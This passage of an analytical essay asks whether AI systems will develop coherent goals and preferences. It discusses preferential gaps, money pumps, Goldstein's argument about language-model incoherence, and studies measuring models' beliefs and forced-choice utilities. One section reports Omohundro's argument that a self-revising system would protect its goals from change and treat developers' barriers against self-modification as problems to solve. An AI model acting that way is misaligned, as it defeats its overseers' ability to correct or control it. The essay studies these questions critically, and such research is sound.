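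Completeness fails when an agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it to the album. But she may still have no preference between them after the dollar is added, even though she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. No utility function can describe these preferences, because the album would need to have the same utility as the egg both with and without the dollar, and then she would not prefer the egg with the dollar.

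This seems to make her exploitable. Suppose she has the egg and the dollar, and a dealer offers her the album for them. She doesn't prefer what she has, so she may accept. The dealer then offers the egg alone for the album, and she may accept that too. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the egg again but without the dollar. However, her preferences never required her to accept either offer, whereas the coffee drinker's preferences led her to make each trade.

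Thornley proposes avoiding the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. When she took the album, she turned down the egg with the dollar. The egg alone is worse than that, so under this rule she refuses the second trade and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg alone to the album.

He also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it turned down A and must now choose between B, which is worse than A, and C. The rule requires it to choose C. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers B to C, in which case C is also worse than A. An agent that foresaw this choice would have known that turning down A could lead only to something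 worse, so it would have kept A.

The proof doesn't cover surprises. Suppose the album burns after the first trade, and the dealer unexpectedly offers the egg alone as compensation. Both the egg and the ashes are worse than the egg with the dollar, so the rule forbids both. She should take the egg, so the rule needs an exception. Thornley replies that an agent that loses out through ignorance needn't have defective preferences. That is a good answer to a charge of irrationality, but systems that work in the world often meet surprises, and their developers will care about the losses whatever the cause.

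The rule also requires memory. If one instance of a model trades the egg and the dollar for the album, and another trades the album for the egg, together they lose the dollar, but neither breaks the rule judging only by the options it has turned down itself. To avoid the loss, the instances would need a shared record of what they have turned down.

A more technical worry is that Thornley's proof assumes strict preferences are transitive. Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys the principle that an agent shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. If Doody is right, agents with preferential gaps must either give up this attractive principle or lose the protection of Thornley's proof.

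Defenders of completeness can also ask what a capable and useful system with such gaps would look like. One example might be a travel agent program that has no preference between a direct flight at dawn and a slower one at noon. A $5 discount on either doesn't change this, so the program shows its user both. It is useful partly because it leaves the choice to the user. These objections show that the rule has drawbacks, but not that pressure to avoid losses would lead to complete preferences instead. A system under that pressure might fill in the gaps, but it might also follow the rule or learn to recognise the dealer.

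Violating expected utility theory also doesn't always lead to a sure loss. Someone who will pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, however small, violates continuity. But she gets a lower chance of the disaster for her penny.

### Reward, competition and self-revision

The third premise combines three kinds of pressure that act on different things. Training changes a network according to reward, so it penalises incoherence by the network's own standards only when that incoherence lowers reward. Circular trades, for example, can survive training if they don't lower the network's score. But a network that pursues an unwanted outcome with perfect coherence will lose reward whenever this makes its answers worse. Training also acts only on the situations it includes, so a network may avoid every money pump it encountered there and still be exploited by a new one.

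Reward could still be an important source of goals. A network that has to finish long tasks in unfamiliar settings may score best if it represents a target result and tries different ways to reach it. The network would then have acquired a goal because having one earned reward, whether or not its preferences were incoherent beforehand.

Competition among deployed systems selects against whatever loses them customers, money or computing power. Omohundro points out that competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A competitor will often find it easier to feed the system false information or to know more about the market than to work out a money pump, and even perfectly coherent preferences don't protect a system from being deceived or knowing less. But anyone with a copy of a model can test thousands of offers on it in private, so they might soon find a weakness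 that would stay hidden in a person.

Organisations can survive strong competition despite having incoherent preferences. Suppose three directors vote on where to open a new branch. The first ranks Leeds over York over Hull, the second York over Hull over Leeds, and the third Hull over Leeds over York. Leeds beats York by two votes to one, York beats Hull, and Hull beats Leeds, so the board's preferences are cyclic even though each director's are consistent. Companies still vote this way, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm and voting has other advantages. A firm can also limit that harm without making its preferences coherent, for example by refusing to reopen a decision for a year. Developers could limit an AI agent's trades in the same way.

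Omohundro relies most on the pressure from self-revision. He argues that a system that examines its own design will consider every possible weakness, including those that no rival has found. It will have an incentive to remove them all, as long as this doesn't take too many resources. It will also try to protect its goals from change, because a future version with different goals would not serve its present ones. If developers try to stop it from modifying itself, it will treat their barriers as problems to solve.

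For this to happen, the system must be able to detect its own incoherence, have the means to change itself, and care enough to do so. A system that meets these conditions already has goals, and probably ones that extend well beyond its current task. Omohundro's qualification also matters, because working out the best action across all possible situations takes far more computation than any realistic system has. Even a system that wanted to be coherent would have to settle for an approximation, and would do better to focus on the mistakes it is likely to make. For example, it might sensibly leave uncorrected a circular preference between three goods that nobody will ever offer it.

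### Habits that depend on context

Some researchers expect trained networks to remain collections of habits, each triggered by certain contexts, however capable they become. Training strengthens a behaviour in the situations where it led to reward, so a habit of checking the error log can grow strong in programming tasks without affecting how the network writes a poem. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they want food, friendship and play for their own sake, and how much they want each changes from hour to hour. Humans have become the most capable species on Earth without becoming expected utility maximisers.

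On this view, a collection of habits wouldn't necessarily choose to become a maximiser either. Most people would hesitate to fix for life how much an evening with friends is worth compared with an evening alone, because they would regret it on some evenings. Greater capability might not lead to coherence by itself, because a system becomes capable largely by learning about the world but has to learn about itself to sort out its aims. A system with limited resources may have to choose between the two.

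Long tasks are the best reason to expect more unity. An agent that spends a week replacing a firm's accounting software will never finish if it favours one database on Monday and another on Tuesday. As developers train systems on longer tasks, they reward whatever keeps thousands of actions directed at one result. A mind full of conflicting impulses can manage this, since someone who can't decide what to do with her life can still play a whole game of chess to win. But her goal of checkmate ends with the game. Similarly, an agent's coherence during the accounting project doesn't show that the same goal will guide its next project, particularly if the goal came from its instructions.

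A second reason is that conflicting habits waste effort, so a compromise might improve the results of all of them. If the coding agent's two habits each tracked the total cost to the firm, using one exchange rate between computing and time could serve both better. But a habit can gain from a compromise only if it is about an outcome. The habit of checking the error log isn't, so it loses nothing when the network writes a poem instead. This makes unification more likely among parts of a network that already work like goals, but gives little reason to expect it among simpler habits.

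A collection of habits could also build something more coherent than itself. If a user asks a coding agent for a program that plans ahead and picks the highest-scoring action, the agent might write one even if its own preferences are incoherent. The program's objective would come from the user's request, so the agent's incoherence need not have played any part in producing the program.

The distinction between coherence during a task and coherence across tasks depends on the tasks being separate. If an agent runs a business for a year with continuous memory, nearly everything it does belongs to one task, so its developers would be rewarding it for pursuing the same result in almost every situation it meets.

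## Whether language models' answers are coherent enough to express beliefs

Any pressure towards coherence can only affect a system that can become coherent. Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models can't, because picking the most likely words is a different task from picking the best bet. If he is right, and beliefs require some minimum of coherence, language models may fall below that minimum however large they grow. In experiments, the best models look more coherent than his argument suggests, at least in their beliefs about single yes-or-no facts.

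### How likely answers lead to a sure loss

A language model's software can choose each next token by always picking the most probable one or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities. Goldstein begins with a model that always picks the most probable token. Suppose Ann and Bob are in a race with several other people. If we ask the model whether Ann will win, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "no" a probability of 0.6, and it does the same for Bob. They can't both win, so when we ask whether Ann or Bob will win, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. The model will therefore answer that Ann won't win, that Bob won't win, and that one of them will.

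Some philosophers think people may answer questions with their best guesses even when the guesses conflict, so Goldstein turns to bets, where conflicts cost money. Imagine that the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about the runners' chances:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Ann wins | Bob wins | Ann or Bob wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
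| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, because the chance that Ann or Bob wins equals the sum of their separate chances. In three separate conversations, we ask the model at what price it would be indifferent between buying and selling a bet that pays $100, first if Ann wins, then if Bob wins, and then if either wins. Its most probable answers are $30 for Ann and $40 for Bob, each with a probability of 0.4. But for "Ann or Bob", hypotheses 2 and 3 agree, so $30 has a probability of 0.6 and $70 has a probability of 0.4.

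A bookmaker can now sell the model the bet on Ann for $30 and the bet on Bob for $40, and buy the bet on "Ann or Bob" from it for $30. The model has then paid $40 more than it received. If Ann or Bob wins, the model collects $100 on one bet and pays $100 on another. If neither wins, no more money changes hands. The model loses $40 in either case.

A person who was unsure between the same three hypotheses would take a weighted average of them. Her prices would be $21 for Ann (0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20), $25 for Bob, and $46 for "Ann or Bob". Since $21 and $25 add up to $46, the bookmaker could not profit from her in this way.

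Goldstein's example about preferences has the same structure. Suppose a model choosing between a beach, a city and a mountain holiday gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking beach-city-mountains, and 0.2 each to city-mountains-beach, mountains-beach-city and mountains-city-beach. The rankings that put the beach above the city have a total weight of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, as do those that put the city above the mountains. Those that put the mountains above the beach total 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. So the model picks the beach over the city, the city over the mountains and the mountains over the beach, and someone could charge it a small fee for each swap. The rankings work like the votes of the three company directors, who were each consistent but produced a cycle as a board.

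Drawing answers at random doesn't help, because the model would sometimes pick the beach over the city and sometimes the reverse. A patient seller might therefore get it to pay for a swap and later pay to undo it.

Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that they reflect how likely the claims themselves are. If the model gives 0.4 to "yes" when we ask whether Ann will win, it should give 0.4 to "no" when we ask whether she will fail to win. He regards violations as defects in their own right. For example, one model had learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, but it couldn't answer when researchers asked who the first woman in space was. This failure was much rarer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.

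He also assumes the model is uncertain about likelihoods and preferences. If hypothesis 1 had a weight of 0.6, the model's most probable prices would be $30, $40 and $70, and the bookmaker could not make a sure profit.

### Answers within one conversation

The bookmaker's profit also depends on asking for the three prices in separate conversations. If the same conversation already includes the model's prices of $30 for Ann and $40 for Bob, the model may be certain that the price for both together should be $70. Goldstein accepts that a language model's design doesn't rule out coherent answers in that case. He suggests that each conversation might contain its own agent, whose beliefs and preferences depend partly on how the model happened to answer the first few questions.

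*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* made a similar suggestion about models whose desires seem unstable, and there is now some evidence for it in the case of beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether the probabilities models state obey basic rules, such as adding up to 1. Answers from different conversations often broke these rules, but the stronger models' answers were mostly coherent within a single conversation.

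This is weaker evidence of coherent beliefs than it might seem, because a model that sees its earlier prices can make the next one fit by simple arithmetic, even if the first was arbitrary. It might first price Ann at $30 in one conversation and at $10 in another, and be coherent in both. Goldstein asks whether we would credit a person with rational beliefs if her bets fitted together only when she remembered the earlier ones. Her first bets might have helped her form coherent beliefs, or she might have incoherent beliefs that she overrides to keep her bets consistent.

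Coherence within a conversation may not last either. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models in repeated games revised their beliefs roughly as they should at first, but less well as play went on. Llama 3.1 70B eventually reacted too weakly to new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same question many times in a row. Their answer probabilities drifted at first, even though a model's own earlier answers are not new evidence about the question.

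Goldstein thinks this could be useful for AI safety. If language models turned against people, we could take away their resources by offering them a series of bad trades in separate conversations. Short conversations might also be safer than long ones, because the models' preferences would have less time to settle. Both ideas seem less promising for agents that keep written records, because those agents can carry their earlier answers from one conversation to the next.

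### Training a model to give the averaged answer

A model might also avoid the loss by doing what the person does. Suppose its training led it to answer "$21" almost every time we asked about Ann, "$25" when we asked about Bob and "$46" when we asked about either. Its prices would be coherent even across separate conversations.

Goldstein doubts that training would produce this solution. A model learns to predict text by many writers, who give different estimates, so it predicts best by spreading its probability over several answers. Developers also often adjust training to discourage extreme predictions. He thinks it would be surprising if a model behaved very differently for sentences about likelihood than for all others.

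This is a good objection for base models, but post-training can reward a model for the accuracy of its answer rather than for matching the variety of human answers. Suppose developers score the model's stated probability that Ann will win with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if she wins, 0 if she loses). Given the three hypotheses, her overall chance of winning is 21%. If the model states 30%, its expected score is 0.21 × 0.7² + 0.79 × 0.3² = 0.174. If it states 21%, its expected score is 0.21 × 0.79² + 0.79 × 0.21² = 0.166, which is the lowest possible, so this kind of training favours the average. A probability near 1 for the words "21%" would then mean that the model is almost certain to write them, not that it is certain about the race.

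Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model could list the three hypotheses, calculate the average and state it, whereas the models in Goldstein's examples answer without this step. His argument therefore shows that a model will be incoherent if its final answers are as varied as its hypotheses, but not that every language model's answers must vary that much. Few real models will put all their probability on one answer, so small lapses in coherence will probably remain, as they do in people.

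Preferences are harder to average than probabilities. If we give a holiday two points for each first place, one for second and none for last, and weight the rankings as before, all three holidays average one point. The model would be indifferent, and the cycle would disappear. But if we count only first places, the beach and the mountains get 0.4 each and the city gets 0.2. We can use the result of the race to judge which stated probabilities were accurate, but we have nothing similar for judging which way of scoring the holidays is correct. Training could still impose one, which would make the model's choices consistent by adding something that its original rankings didn't contain.

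### Whether incoherent answers rule out beliefs

A model's internal states might be coherent even if its answers aren't. For example, Hofweber and colleagues derive credences from the probabilities of assent and dissent, which can add up correctly whatever word the model writes. Goldstein replies that such states don't function as beliefs. Beliefs combine with desires to make some actions more attractive than others, but a language model picks words by how probable they are, and desires don't affect that step.

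He concedes that this reply isn't decisive. A network might contain something like credences and utilities in its earlier layers, and use them to set the token probabilities so that the best action is also the most likely output. But he thinks the resulting answers would still be incoherent. On many theories of mind, states count as beliefs only if the actions they cause mostly fit together.

People have incoherent preferences too, so Goldstein has to explain why their incoherence matters less. He says we can describe a person as generally acting on her beliefs and desires, with some random noise or a few known biases. He thinks a language model's incoherence is different because we can already explain it completely by saying that the model follows its token probabilities.

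Explaining a model's answers by its token probabilities doesn't seem to compete with explaining them by its beliefs. To predict an answer from the probabilities, we would have to calculate them, much as Dennett's Martian had to calculate the movements of particles. If we suppose instead that the model thinks Ann is unlikely to win, we can predict how it will answer dozens of questions about her. Whether such predictions succeed depends on how widespread the incoherence is. Goldstein leaves that open, and suggests measuring whether models are coherent about as often as people are.

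### Sixteen answers about one case

Smolin and Wilder made such a measurement possible for one kind of belief. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases were patients from a US national health survey who might have chronic kidney disease. The Werewolf cases came from games in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the social science cases, the model had to predict which of two conditions in a survey experiment would have the higher average result.

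Of the 16 outputs for each case, three were assessments of how likely the yes-or-no fact was: a numerical probability, a choice from a verbal scale and a choice between ranges. The other 13 were decisions. In the medical domain, one prompt asked only whether to screen the patient. Four told the model to screen if the probability of disease reached a stated threshold, four offered a bet on the disease, and four stated how bad missing a case would be compared with screening someone healthy.

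Smolin and Wilder matched these prompts so that different wordings called for the same decision. If a correct bet gains r points and a wrong one loses 1, the bet is worth accepting when the probability of being correct is above 1/(r + 1). A bet that gains four points is therefore worth accepting when that probability is above 20%. The same threshold applies to screening when a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test, and other prompts state the 20% threshold explicitly.

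Their hidden number for each case, z, lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief. For a decision j, the probability that the model chooses "yes" depends on z as follows:

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case in a domain, and βⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Together, αⱼ and βⱼ set the threshold at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and βⱼ determines how sharply the model switches from "no" to "yes" around it. Suppose the threshold is one third (odds of 1:2) and z is 0.5 (odds of 1:1, twice the threshold's odds). If βⱼ is 1, the odds of "yes" are 2:1, or 67%. If βⱼ is 4, they are 2⁴:1, or 94%.

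To test this formula, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the three assessments alone and used it to predict the decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the assessments. They measured accuracy partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. For the best models, predictions also remained accurate for wordings and domains that weren't used to fit the formula. Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't improve the predictions.

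This is good evidence against the view that language models' answers are too disorderly to express beliefs. The models answered the 16 prompts separately, so they couldn't adjust an answer to match earlier ones. But the study doesn't test the kind of coherence that fails in Goldstein's race. All the prompts for a case concern the same event, so a model that gave 60% to kidney disease and 60% to its absence could still do well.

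### Weaker models and separate lines of reasoning

Wording affected the decisions of less capable models more. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that these models lack beliefs. A single hidden number still explained some of the correlation among their answers, but the models converted it into decisions differently depending on the wording. This effect of wording was largely absent in the strongest model they examined for it.

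The weaker models may be less coherent than these figures suggest. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all 16 answers were readable, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and all of them for GPT-5.6 Terra. If a model gives more unreadable answers when it is confused, excluding those cases makes it look more coherent than it is.

It would be convenient for developers if they could find out what a model believes by asking it. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance they got by using all the other answers. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide.

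They also tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to one instance of it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Evidence from one piece still helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than evidence from the same piece. So instances of a model seem to start with similar beliefs and then reach partly different ones as they reason. This fits Goldstein's suggestion that each conversation has its own agent, provided the agents have a lot in common.

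### When stated probabilities and decisions come apart

An earlier study that Wilder also worked on looks less favourable at first. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, each on four medical tasks.

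If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether the patient is ill, adding its diagnosis should not improve predictions of the patient's true condition. It did improve them in all 16 combinations of model and task, reducing the error on average by about 15% for Llama and by 5 or 6% for the others, with wide margins of uncertainty. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models had relevant information that their stated probabilities left out, but that the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

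A model could fail this test without concealing anything. It might round its estimate to 20% for two patients and still recommend treatment only for the one who seems slightly sicker. It could also fail if it gives its probability and its diagnosis in separate conversations. If it reasons afresh each time, the two answers are like the opinions of two doctors who read the same notes, and a second opinion usually adds something to the first. Smolin and Wilder's estimate draws on many answers, which may explain why they found that capable models' decisions contained little information beyond it. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a single stated number can be an imperfect report of a belief that many answers together reveal quite well.

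Yamin and colleagues also checked whether diagnoses changed in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others the results didn't establish a steady change, and Llama's diagnoses of children with fever changed in the wrong direction. The tests require assuming that how much the model values a diagnosis depends only on the diagnosis and the patient's true condition. If that value could also depend on the patient's notes, any set of diagnoses would maximise some utility function, as any series of movements did for the twitching robot.

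Another test checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of heart disease, but 40% if she smokes and 10% if she doesn't. If it also gives her a 50% chance of being a smoker, her overall chance of heart disease should be 25%, not 20%. The models usually made larger errors of this kind than a simple statistical program trained on the data. The models whose diagnoses best matched their stated probabilities weren't reliably more consistent, so a belief can evidently guide decisions without obeying the axioms of probability.

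Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger mismatches in seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the models' confidence about open questions on a forecasting site, then gave them the market's odds and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model bet on the side favoured by its stated or measured confidence in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against their own confidence more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the task.

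Learning the market's odds doesn't easily justify this. If a model gives an event 60% and the market gives it 80%, the model might sensibly move to 70%, but it should still bet against the event. The result is more puzzling because a model's bets mostly went the same way under two different instructions about what to maximise. Something other than the confidence the researchers had measured was consistently guiding the bets. It could have been a habit of backing the favourite, for example.

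Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong, to see whether they defended the ones they were more confident about. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On one set of hard science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more likely to give up the answers it was more confident about. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well its actions would match its beliefs. Good calibration, which means that events the model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, did not guarantee that they would match either.

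Pal and colleagues' results probably differ from Smolin and Wilder's partly because the two studies tested entirely different models, and Smolin and Wilder also found weaker models less coherent. The studies also apply different standards. Suppose a model takes a bet only when it is at least 50% confident, although the bet is worthwhile at 33%. Smolin and Wilder would find its bets predictable and attribute a belief to it. Pal and colleagues would find that it often bet wrongly given its confidence. Both would be right, because the model's belief affects its bets consistently but not as its instructions require.

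### Changing beliefs in response to evidence

A model could have a coherent set of beliefs at each moment and still change them badly. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a credence in response to evidence. Pal and colleagues gave models part of a patient's record, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. They compared each model's new credence with the one Bayes' theorem implied, given the model's own estimates of how likely the new evidence was. The typical gap ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' new credences generally predicted the diagnosis less accurately than their original ones.

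These models had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers calculated the credence from that letter's probability. Smolin and Wilder asked models to reason before answering, which may explain some of the difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* also found that models didn't revise their beliefs accurately when they answered without reasoning.

Larger language models seem to be more coherent, even without post-training. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested base models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely. This suggests that incoherence can shrink a good deal in models trained only to predict text. Goldstein argues only that scale can't remove incoherence altogether, which is compatible with this finding.

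It isn't obvious that a model should always follow Bayes' theorem more closely. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from the revision that the theorem requires. Some came close, while others seemed to use a rule of thumb that the model had learned, and these often performed better on the task.

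Errors in a model's starting assumptions may explain why a less coherent answer can be more accurate. Suppose a model estimates that 10% of patients like this one have a disease, and that a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 50% of those who don't. After a positive result, Bayes' theorem requires a credence of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or 17%. But if only 10% of healthy patients really test positive, the correct figure is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. A model that answers 45% contradicts its own estimates but is much closer to the correct figure.

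Joyce's theorem about accuracy is compatible with this result, because it doesn't imply that every way of becoming coherent is an improvement. Our model could become coherent by correcting its mistaken assumption about healthy patients or by lowering its credence from 45% to 17%. Training that rewarded only coherence would reward either change, while training that rewarded good diagnoses might leave the incoherence in place. So a lapse in coherence is weak evidence that a model has no beliefs, and can even be a sign that its answers fit the facts better than the answers its stated assumptions imply.

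### Payoffs that come from the prompt

None of these studies shows that a model has goals of its own. In 12 of Smolin and Wilder's 13 decisions, the prompt states a threshold, the payoffs of a bet or the penalties for errors. The model needs to have a belief about the patient and follow instructions, but it doesn't need to care whether the patient is ill. Pal and colleagues likewise told models what to maximise. Yamin and colleagues did not specify payoffs, but a model passes their tests if some set of values makes its diagnoses fit the stated probabilities, so passing is little evidence of what the model values.

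The remaining decision in each domain gives no payoffs. When the prompt asks only whether to screen a patient, the threshold a model uses reflects how it weighs a missed case against a needless test, which is closer to a preference. But a user still set the task, and the model may have learned this weighing from medical guidelines in its training text.

We may learn more from cases in which models ignore the stated payoffs. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and declining to answer earns nothing. A model should then answer only when its confidence is above 90%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was often informative, but that they mostly kept answering when heavy penalties made answering a bad idea. A model that states 60% and answers anyway might be reporting its belief accurately and have a strong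 tendency to give answers, perhaps because post-training rewarded it for answering. Or it might have failed to connect the penalty with its confidence. To tell whether the tendency is anything like a desire, we would have to see whether it also shapes the model's choices when no prompt specifies what to maximise.

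## Whether language models show stable preferences and pursue goals

In experiments on belief, researchers usually give the model a goal, so the results reveal little about the model's own preferences. Other researchers set no goal and ask models which of two outcomes they prefer. Capable models rank outcomes with surprising consistency, but there is much less evidence that they act to bring about the ones they rank highly.

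### Forced choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They gave 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and told them to reply only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

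A model may choose differently from one attempt to the next. Mazeika and colleagues therefore fitted a formula in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², instead of one fixed utility. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the number in brackets is 1 and the model should pick x about 84% of the time. Since each outcome has only one average utility, the formula can't describe a model that usually picks x over y, y over z and z over x. So we can judge how coherent a model's choices are by how well the formula predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it.

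The formula predicted choices better for more capable models. These models also chose more decisively, and their preferences contained fewer cycles. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but for the largest models less than 1% did. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

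Mazeika and colleagues interpret the decisiveness as a sign that preferences become more complete. But the prompt didn't let models decline to choose, so they couldn't directly express a preferential gap. Undecided models often picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference and average the two orders to get an even split. The formula fits much better after averaging, which supports their interpretation. However, someone with a preferential gap might also answer "A" both times. Adding a dollar to one option, as in the egg and wedding album example, would be a better test.

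Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives to calculate that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the rankings. They translated the questions, added typing errors, reworded the request, relabelled the options and put long software logs before each question. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same. But in every test, the models had to pick one of the two outcomes.

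In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the 11 countries that Mazeika and colleagues had used. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, its answers favoured some countries over others, much as in the earlier study. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it gave that answer in every comparison.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format largely creates the preferences models express. The neutral answers are hard to explain as signs of real but weak preferences, since an exchange rate of ten to one is not weak. But post-training may have taught GPT-4o to call all nationalities equal whenever it can, without removing a bias that affects its other choices. An employer may sincerely say that he treats all applicants alike and still favour some of them when he has to pick one. To test whether GPT-4o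 does the same, researchers would need to examine decisions in which nationality matters but isn't the topic. The experiment also covered only one model and averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates.

Khan and colleagues found instability in other settings too. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the answer scale, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than a standard deviation of the differences between countries' answers. In another test, models rated job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Some of their preferences changed considerably when they had to give reasons first, or when the prompt called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

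This doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues' checks, because averaging over both orders cancels some of the instability. Averaging makes sense for measuring what a model prefers overall, but a model in use answers one version of a question in one setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' rankings of countries changed with the deployment context. So even though software logs didn't change GPT-4o's rankings, other contexts might.

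Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced choices with seven newer models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of new choices on average, and at least 89% for every model and type of outcome. A model's choices therefore fit together well when researchers keep asking in the same way, but asking differently may produce a different set of choices.

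### Whether the rankings guide action

A utility function that fits a language model's choices summarises them, but the choices may not come from desires. A film critic can rank every film of the year consistently without wanting to see most of them again. Similarly, a language model has learned from an enormous number of human judgements about what is good and bad, and it could use what it learned to rank outcomes without being disposed to bring any of them about.

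Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and had it choose between outcomes. The utilities inferred from its choices as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Few people would infer that Llama wants what Sanders wants in one conversation and what Trump wants in the next. When a prompt names nobody, the model might likewise be producing the preferences of a typical AI assistant.

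More capable models also gave more similar rankings, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlap in the models' training text. We would expect this similarity if the models were reporting widely shared judgements. But it doesn't prove that they are only reporting such judgements, because people also acquire many of their desires from one another.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the utilities guide decisions. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the rankings don't depend on having to answer "A" or "B". But these answers still describe choices in imagined situations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) also uses imagined situations, comparing the principles that models endorse with their choices in detailed scenarios. According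 to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the principles and choices diverged substantially.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They told each model that it was entering an essay competition and that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if its essay won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, such as saving the lives of a favoured group. In the other, it came from the bottom third. They repeated the test with grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three language models then judged which of the two texts was better, without seeing what the sponsor had offered.

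The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice.

| Prompt | Compared with | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
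| Offers an outcome the model ranks high | Offers an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Stresses that the model must do well | Leaves this out | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offers a harmful outcome | Mentions no sponsor | 40.5% |

The models clearly had room to improve, so we would expect a larger effect if the rankings reflected strong desires of the ordinary human kind. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't simply ignore its promises, since they wrote worse when it promised something harmful. Post-training may have taught them to hold back at any mention of harm, in which case the harmful offers are a poor guide to how models treat other incentives. The confidence interval is also consistent with a small effect.

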